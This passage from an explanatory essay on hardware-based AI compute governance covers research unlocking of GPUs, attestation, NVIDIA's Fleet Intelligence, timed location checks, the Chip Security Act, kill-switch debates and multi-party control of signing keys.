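Supporters of a general unlock can point to uses that a vendor may neglect. Independent auditors could test firmware that customers otherwise have to trust. Owners could repair a fault without waiting for a signed fix. They could also keep machines in use after support ends, when the vendor earns little from them. Nouveau shows that losing vendor support is a real concern.

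Unlocked chips would also help research on governance. A team that designed a compute meter or an operating licence in firmware can't test it on an H100 unless NVIDIA signs the firmware. This requirement gives the manufacturer some control over who can develop limits on its products, as well as who can remove them.

The main objection is that a chip cannot check why someone wants to unlock it. The DMCA exemption depends on purpose and conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, but a chip can check only a key or a signature. If anyone could qualify as a researcher by ticking a box, a company trying to evade a compute cap would do so. If only people with university posts qualified, the rule would exclude independent developers, like many of those who work on open drivers, and a company could still get around it by funding a cooperative professor.

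This objection is serious because, at the rate in the chip-hour example, about 800 unlocked GPUs could complete a 10²⁵-operation run in a year. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs could escape the limit by describing 8% of them as research machines.

People will sometimes use unlocked chips to find flaws that also work on locked ones. This is another argument for keeping chips closed, but a weaker one. A state or a criminal group can study chips in secret without an unlock mode or an exemption. Closing the chip probably hinders them less than it hinders researchers such as Gu and colleagues, who report what they find to the vendor.

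Researchers need only a handful of unlocked chips for auditing, but it would take hundreds or thousands to undermine an enforced limit. Capping the number of chips that can be unlocked would therefore preserve most of the research value. The cap could be too restrictive after support ends, when an owner may want to unlock a whole data centre.

It could help if manufacturers delayed unlocking until a generation of chips was no longer useful for frontier development, or until support ended if that was later, and then let owners unlock every chip of that generation. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation stops being useful for this purpose 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. The estimate assumes that total computing power keeps growing quickly, and the period would be longer if growth slowed. A delay suits a rule about the largest training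 runs better than it suits a rule with a fixed threshold such as 10²⁵ operations, which enough old chips can still perform.

### Narrower kinds of access

Researchers could get deeper access without a general unlock in several ways:

| Option | Who decides | What researchers could study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-signed debug token | The vendor, each time | Whatever the token opens on an ordinary chip | The vendor can refuse a critic |
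| Special research device | The vendor, when it selects participants | Most of the firmware, with the researcher's own code | It may differ from the chips that customers use |
| Open design | Nobody, once it is public | Source code and simulations | The factory may have built something else |
| Unlock limited by number or connections | The owner, within a set limit | Replaceable firmware on a few chips | Owners can split into several organisations |
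| Supervised laboratory | The laboratory, with the manufacturer's help | Firmware and physical attacks | Places are few and publication may need approval |

A debug token lets the researcher examine the same hardware that customers use. But a well-designed chip blocks access to its secrets before it enables debugging, so the researcher can't watch how it handles a real signing key. The vendor could also refuse to sign the token unless the researcher agrees to keep the findings secret.

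Apple instead lends researchers it selects a Security Research Device, an iPhone with special fuses, for a year at a time. They can run their own code on it with high privileges without first breaking the phone's protections, and Apple requires them to report the flaws they find. The research version of the start-up software won't run on an ordinary iPhone, so a leaked copy wouldn't unlock customers' phones.

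A manufacturer could produce a small batch of research accelerators in the same way. If their fuses and identity keys marked them as research chips, no verifier would mistake them for ordinary ones. The manufacturer could then open even the processor that signs reports, which a general unlock would have to leave closed. Such chips would have helped with the questions that Gu and colleagues couldn't answer. However, the manufacturer would choose who got a chip, and researchers would have to repeat important tests on an ordinary GPU to check that it behaved the same way.

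Anyone can already read and simulate open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra without applying for access. Petrie and Aarne want their guarantee processor to be open partly because auditors may find it harder to check firmware on a proprietary chip than to check a dedicated processor built for inspection. An open root of trust would still leave the rest of the accelerator closed, so it would help more with auditing attestation reports than with repairing the GPU.

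A limited unlock would give owners more freedom. Nobody has built one for AI chips, but it could work like this:

1. The owner sends a registrar the identities of up to 64 chips.
2. The registrar checks that the owner has no other unlocked chips and signs the list. It doesn't ask what the research is about.
3. Each chip verifies the signature, finds its own identity on the list, wipes itself and restarts unlocked.
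4. The chip's fast connections, which the owner still can't alter, accept only other chips on the same list.

At the same illustrative rate as before, the 64 chips could perform

64 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations

in a year, or 8% of the EU's threshold. Thirteen organisations with 64 chips each could reach the threshold together in about a year, so the registrar would have to recognise companies with the same owner. The restricted connections would make such cooperation slower, though developers have already trained smaller models over ordinary internet links. Sixty-four chips would be plenty for most firmware research, including work on encrypted links between eight GPUs. They wouldn't be enough to study faults that appear only in clusters of thousands.

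A supervised laboratory could allow the deepest access. It would keep unlocked accelerators on its own premises, where staff could stop anyone from removing them or connecting them to a larger cluster. Visitors could attempt physical attacks that destroy chips, which few universities could afford to do with their own H100s. Driver developers who have no Hopper hardware could test their software there too. The manufacturer would still have to supply special chips or sign test firmware, but it couldn't turn away a particular critic if it had to agree in advance to serve every project the laboratory accepted.

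## Who would demand these reports, and who should control the keys?

Anyone who wants an attestation report from an NVIDIA chip depends on NVIDIA, because the company certifies the chips, signs their firmware and publishes the reference values. Customers with private data already use these reports, and a security standard for AI developers now calls for them. Export-control authorities have begun to rely on related checks. If countries sign a treaty on AI, they might need reports from one another's chips.

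| Who wants the report | What it has to show | Whom they distrust |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with private data | This job is on a genuine GPU with approved firmware, CC-On and no debug access | The data centre's operator |
| An AI developer protecting its model | Every chip that receives the model is on the developer's list and has the right configuration | Spies, including any among its staff and suppliers |
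| An export-control authority | This particular chip is still at an approved site | The buyer |
| A party to a treaty | Every registered chip has followed the agreed rule, and nobody has changed the rule | The other governments and their companies |

### Customers and AI developers

The hospital is the easiest to satisfy. Intel already offers a combined check of a confidential virtual machine and its GPU, which covers most of what the hospital wants to know. Some customers also need to know where the machine is. An IETF draft, which is not a standard, describes operators who need proof that sensitive work runs only on approved, untampered hardware within approved borders. According to the draft, current tools check the hardware and its location separately, and neither check is complete.

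An AI developer has a different secret to protect, its model's weights. These are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run it. RAND, a US research organisation, defined five security levels for weights in 2024. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The SL5 standard of May 2026 calls for accelerators that attest their identity and configuration.

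A developer could use attestation reports to decide which chips get its model's weights. It would store the weights encrypted and keep the decryption key on a separate server. Before releasing the key, that server would check each chip's identity against an inventory and its settings against a policy. Google does the same kind of identity check on the parts of its own machines.

The developer often owns these chips, so it has no reason to falsify their reports. But a state might steal the manufacturer's signing key or compel the manufacturer to sign malicious firmware. A developer worried about this would want chips that also require its own signature on firmware, as chips with Caliptra do.

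### Fleet Intelligence, from optional to required

Export authorities care about a much simpler fact, a chip's location. The main existing tool is Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA announced in December 2025 as opt-in software for data centres to monitor their GPUs. NVIDIA said at the time that customers would install it themselves and that it could read a GPU's state but not change it.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool became less optional within a year. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, which get preferred access to chips. According to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, NVIDIA announced on 30 November that it would require the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are companies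 that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. The non-US providers would use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips when they are audited by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

The customer installs an open-source program, called an agent, on each server. NVIDIA says the agent collects signed measurements from the GPU daily or on request and sends them to the company's remote attestation service. The customer then sees a pass or fail result on a dashboard.

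The agent also sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors. NVIDIA doesn't describe these as signed by the GPU, so an operator who controls the server could presumably alter them more easily than the measurements.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is NVIDIA's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of those GPUs can attest. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. According to NVIDIA's installation notes, it also attests only machines that are not in confidential computing mode, so the GPUs that process the hospital's records with CC-On would need a separate check.

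TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement and didn't explain how it would verify location during audits. NVIDIA also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* found no published penalties for noncompliance.

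A smuggler who has taken a GPU to another country is unlikely to install the agent there. An inspector can instead look for chips that have stopped reporting, by comparing the reports with the provider's purchases. This could catch a cloud company that diverts part of its stock, but it is much less useful against a shell company that imports chips, relabels them and then disappears. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the shell-company method as the usual one.

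### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

GPS doesn't work well for checking a chip's location because its signals are too weak inside data centres and fairly easy to fake. The leading alternative is the timed challenge that Ansari discusses, in which a chip answers a server at a known place. In December 2025, an NVIDIA official told reporters that the company's software could use the GPU's confidential computing functions to estimate location from delays in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. TRT World, which reported this, described the feature as an optional update that NVIDIA had demonstrated privately but not released.

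Suppose a GPU is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur. A server in that city sends it a nonce and receives the signed answer 10 milliseconds later. Even at the speed of light, the chip can't be farther away than

300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres.

Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip isn't in Shenzhen. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy. The time the chip takes to sign its answer also adds to the delay. An extra 20 milliseconds would raise the chip's maximum possible distance to 4,500 kilometres, unless the protocol separated the timed reply from the slower signature.

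Without the signature, any computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer in place of a GPU in Shenzhen, so the check depends on the chip's attested identity.

IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The lower estimate that Ansari cites was based on only several dozen servers. A demonstration with H100s used Google's existing cloud servers, so the cost could be lower still. All of these costs are small compared with the value of the chips.

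Checking a chip's location doesn't verify its safety settings, though. A GPU at its approved address can run an AI model with its safeguards removed, and can do so for a customer in another country. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). New Commerce Department rules on remote access had taken effect two weeks earlier. Enforcing them requires evidence of who is using a chip, which a location check doesn't provide.

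### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced by members of both parties in May 2025, would make anti-smuggling checks mandatory for advanced chips sent abroad. The original Senate bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification. Critics thought this was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. Supporters replied that existing chips already contained the necessary keys, and IAPS thought the work could take as little as six months.

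Later drafts allowed more ways to comply. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website accepted regular site audits and company certifications as well as timed location checks. A June 2026 version (House Rules Committee, 2026) set a one-year deadline and required a mechanism that allowed "reliable verification" of whether a chip had been illegally diverted.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could reduce global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). Later that month, Senator Cotton's office (2026) released a letter in which the bill's sponsors conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that companies could sell more freely with better ways to detect diversion. A House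 committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, doubts that the checks are infeasible. He told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could do what the bill required, though they never put it in writing. Infobae, which relayed the interview, reports that NVIDIA didn't confirm his account. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that such checks are feasible, at least on its newest chips. But the tool runs on the server, and nobody has published a test of it against a determined smuggler.

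The Act gained support in November, when NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed became a political scandal. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, over suspected smuggling to China, and it denies wrongdoing. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports of his relationship with one of its executives, and returned 11 days later. By then the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

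WBJB's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that NVIDIA now saw more clearly how China might try to obtain restricted technology. Shortly before the hearing, Scott gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence package, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was not yet law because both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion.

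The Act would help the US government find a chip but wouldn't let it switch the chip off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. Whoever held the key that signs the licences could then stop a customer's machines by not signing licences for them.

### Kill switches and the Clipper chip

Foreign customers noticed this possibility long before Foster announced his plan. In mid-2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, questioned NVIDIA about the H20, a chip the company made for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator demanded documents on an alleged backdoor, a hidden means of access, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Windows Central linked the regulator's concerns partly to comments by US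 officials about adding trackers to exported chips.

NVIDIA responded in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which its chief security officer, David Reber, denied that its GPUs contained any of the three and argued that they never should. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Anyone who stole or misused a kill switch could disable hospitals' scanners along with everyone else's machines. Reber accepted tools such as "find my phone" because they are optional software under the user's control.

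Fleet Intelligence doesn't contradict the denial, since it is software that can't disable a GPU. But Reber distinguished acceptable tools from traps by whether their use is a choice, and a neocloud loses that choice once NVIDIA requires it to install the software. Fleet Intelligence also sends information about a foreign data centre to an American company, which a government might reasonably dislike even if there is no kill switch.

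Outsiders can't fully check the denial either, because most of the GPU's firmware is closed. For the same reason, China's regulator can't prove its suspicion and NVIDIA can't disprove it.

Reber's main precedent was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 for encrypted telephones. The National Security Agency designed it so that the authorities could listen in with legal permission. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one with NIST and one with a part of the Treasury. During a call, the chip sent the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators could combine the two halves to recover the conversation's key and decrypt the call.

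In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a flaw in this arrangement. The receiving chip accepted the block if a 16-bit checksum was right, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, after about

2¹⁶ = 65,536

attempts on average. The call would still be encrypted, but the block would be useless to investigators. Buyers mostly stayed away from the chip, and the government abandoned the plan. NVIDIA emphasises that such systems give attackers a way in, but Blaze's flaw let users escape the government's control. Both are relevant to AI chips, because a badly designed licence could be dangerous for honest customers and easy for a dishonest one to avoid.

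Unlike the Clipper chip, attestation doesn't require anyone to keep a copy of the chip's secret key, because a verifier needs only public keys. A government can therefore check where a GPU is, or which firmware it runs, without being able to decrypt the hospital's records. The Clipper comparison fits an off-switch better, because somebody has to guard a key that can affect every chip.

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, has a more practical objection to governance through hardware. In a 2024 essay, he stressed that owners with physical access may defeat a mechanism, and that chips sold without it will remain in use for years. On this view, governments should first consider simpler controls, such as rules for cloud companies. Past smuggling and the physical attacks on signing keys support his caution. His argument is weaker against location checks that run on chips already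 in use, and governments have started with these checks.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, argued that governance on the chip needn't involve secret monitoring or insecure backdoors, and that much of the necessary technology was already in commercial products. The flexHEG designers go further and would publish the guarantee processor's design so that rival governments could inspect it. These replies address the fear of a hidden function well, but they can't reassure a customer who objects to a known one, such as a licence that a foreign government can decline to renew.

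### Who should hold the keys?

The dispute over control is about the keys that sign firmware, certificates and permissions. The hospital, BIS and a foreign regulator could all verify the same GPU without holding any of these keys, so they only need to agree on who may change what the GPU does.

| Who controls the signing keys | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | It knows the chip and can fix flaws quickly | Everyone has to trust it, and any government that can compel it |
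| The owner | It can refuse updates it doesn't want | It can remove a limit meant to restrain it |
| One government | It can enforce its own rules | Foreign buyers have to trust that government |
| Several parties that sign together | None of them can change the rules alone | They may disagree, or act too slowly |

NVIDIA's control is convenient for export enforcement, but it makes the authorities rely on the company that sells the chips to run the service that checks them. Congress is also investigating NVIDIA over where some of the chips went. Huang had said that NVIDIA "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, but Senator Elizabeth Warren replied at the hearing that some were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. Signed reports that BIS could verify itself would be better evidence than NVIDIA's count, although BIS would still rely on NVIDIA's certificates.

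A key held by the chip's owner suits a developer that wants to protect its weights from a compromised manufacturer, but by itself it doesn't help a regulator that wants to restrain that developer. A key held by a single government solves this problem within one country, but it would probably confirm China's suspicions about any chip exported with it.

For a treaty, joint control is the only one of these arrangements that doesn't ask one side to trust the other. The simplest method is to store several public keys in the chip and require a minimum number of valid signatures. If any k of n parties can approve a change, the consequences are easy to work out:

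| Rule | Keys a thief must steal | Keys that can be lost safely | Parties needed to block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| k of n | k | n − k | n − k + 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Parties can also split one private key, so that the chip has to store only one public key. In a method called secret sharing, the key is a number s, and a trusted setup picks a random number a and a prime p. Each party x then receives the share

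f(x) = s + ax (mod p).

With s = 7, a = 5 and p = 23, three parties get 12, 17 and 22. Any two can find a from the difference between their shares and then calculate s. One share alone is compatible with every value of s from 0 to 22. Real systems use far larger numbers and can produce a joint signature without ever assembling the whole key. They can also generate the shares jointly, so nobody has to be trusted with s at the start.

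The number of signatures matters less than who the signers are. The same government held both halves of the Clipper chip's key, so splitting it did little to reassure people who distrusted that government. Two rival countries might insist that both sign. If they added an international body and required two signatures out of three, the body and one country could outvote the other country.

Requiring everyone's signature protects each country from an unwelcome rule, but it also lets any one country block an urgent security fix. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor could require different numbers of signatures for different updates. For example, three of five parties might be enough to fix a flaw, while raising a compute cap would need all five. Someone could then present a new rule as a fix, so each party would need the source code and a reproducible build to check in its own laboratory what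 the update changed before signing it.

Disagreement would also disrupt a licensing scheme more than a reporting scheme. If the parties can't agree on a firmware update, reporting chips keep running the old version and signing accurate reports about it. Licensed chips, including any in the hospital, stop when their licences run out unless the parties agree to renew them. A treaty would therefore have to specify what happens after a deadlock. It could let chips fall back to small-scale work, as Petrie and colleagues suggest for expired licences, but each government would want to know how much computing its rival could still do then.
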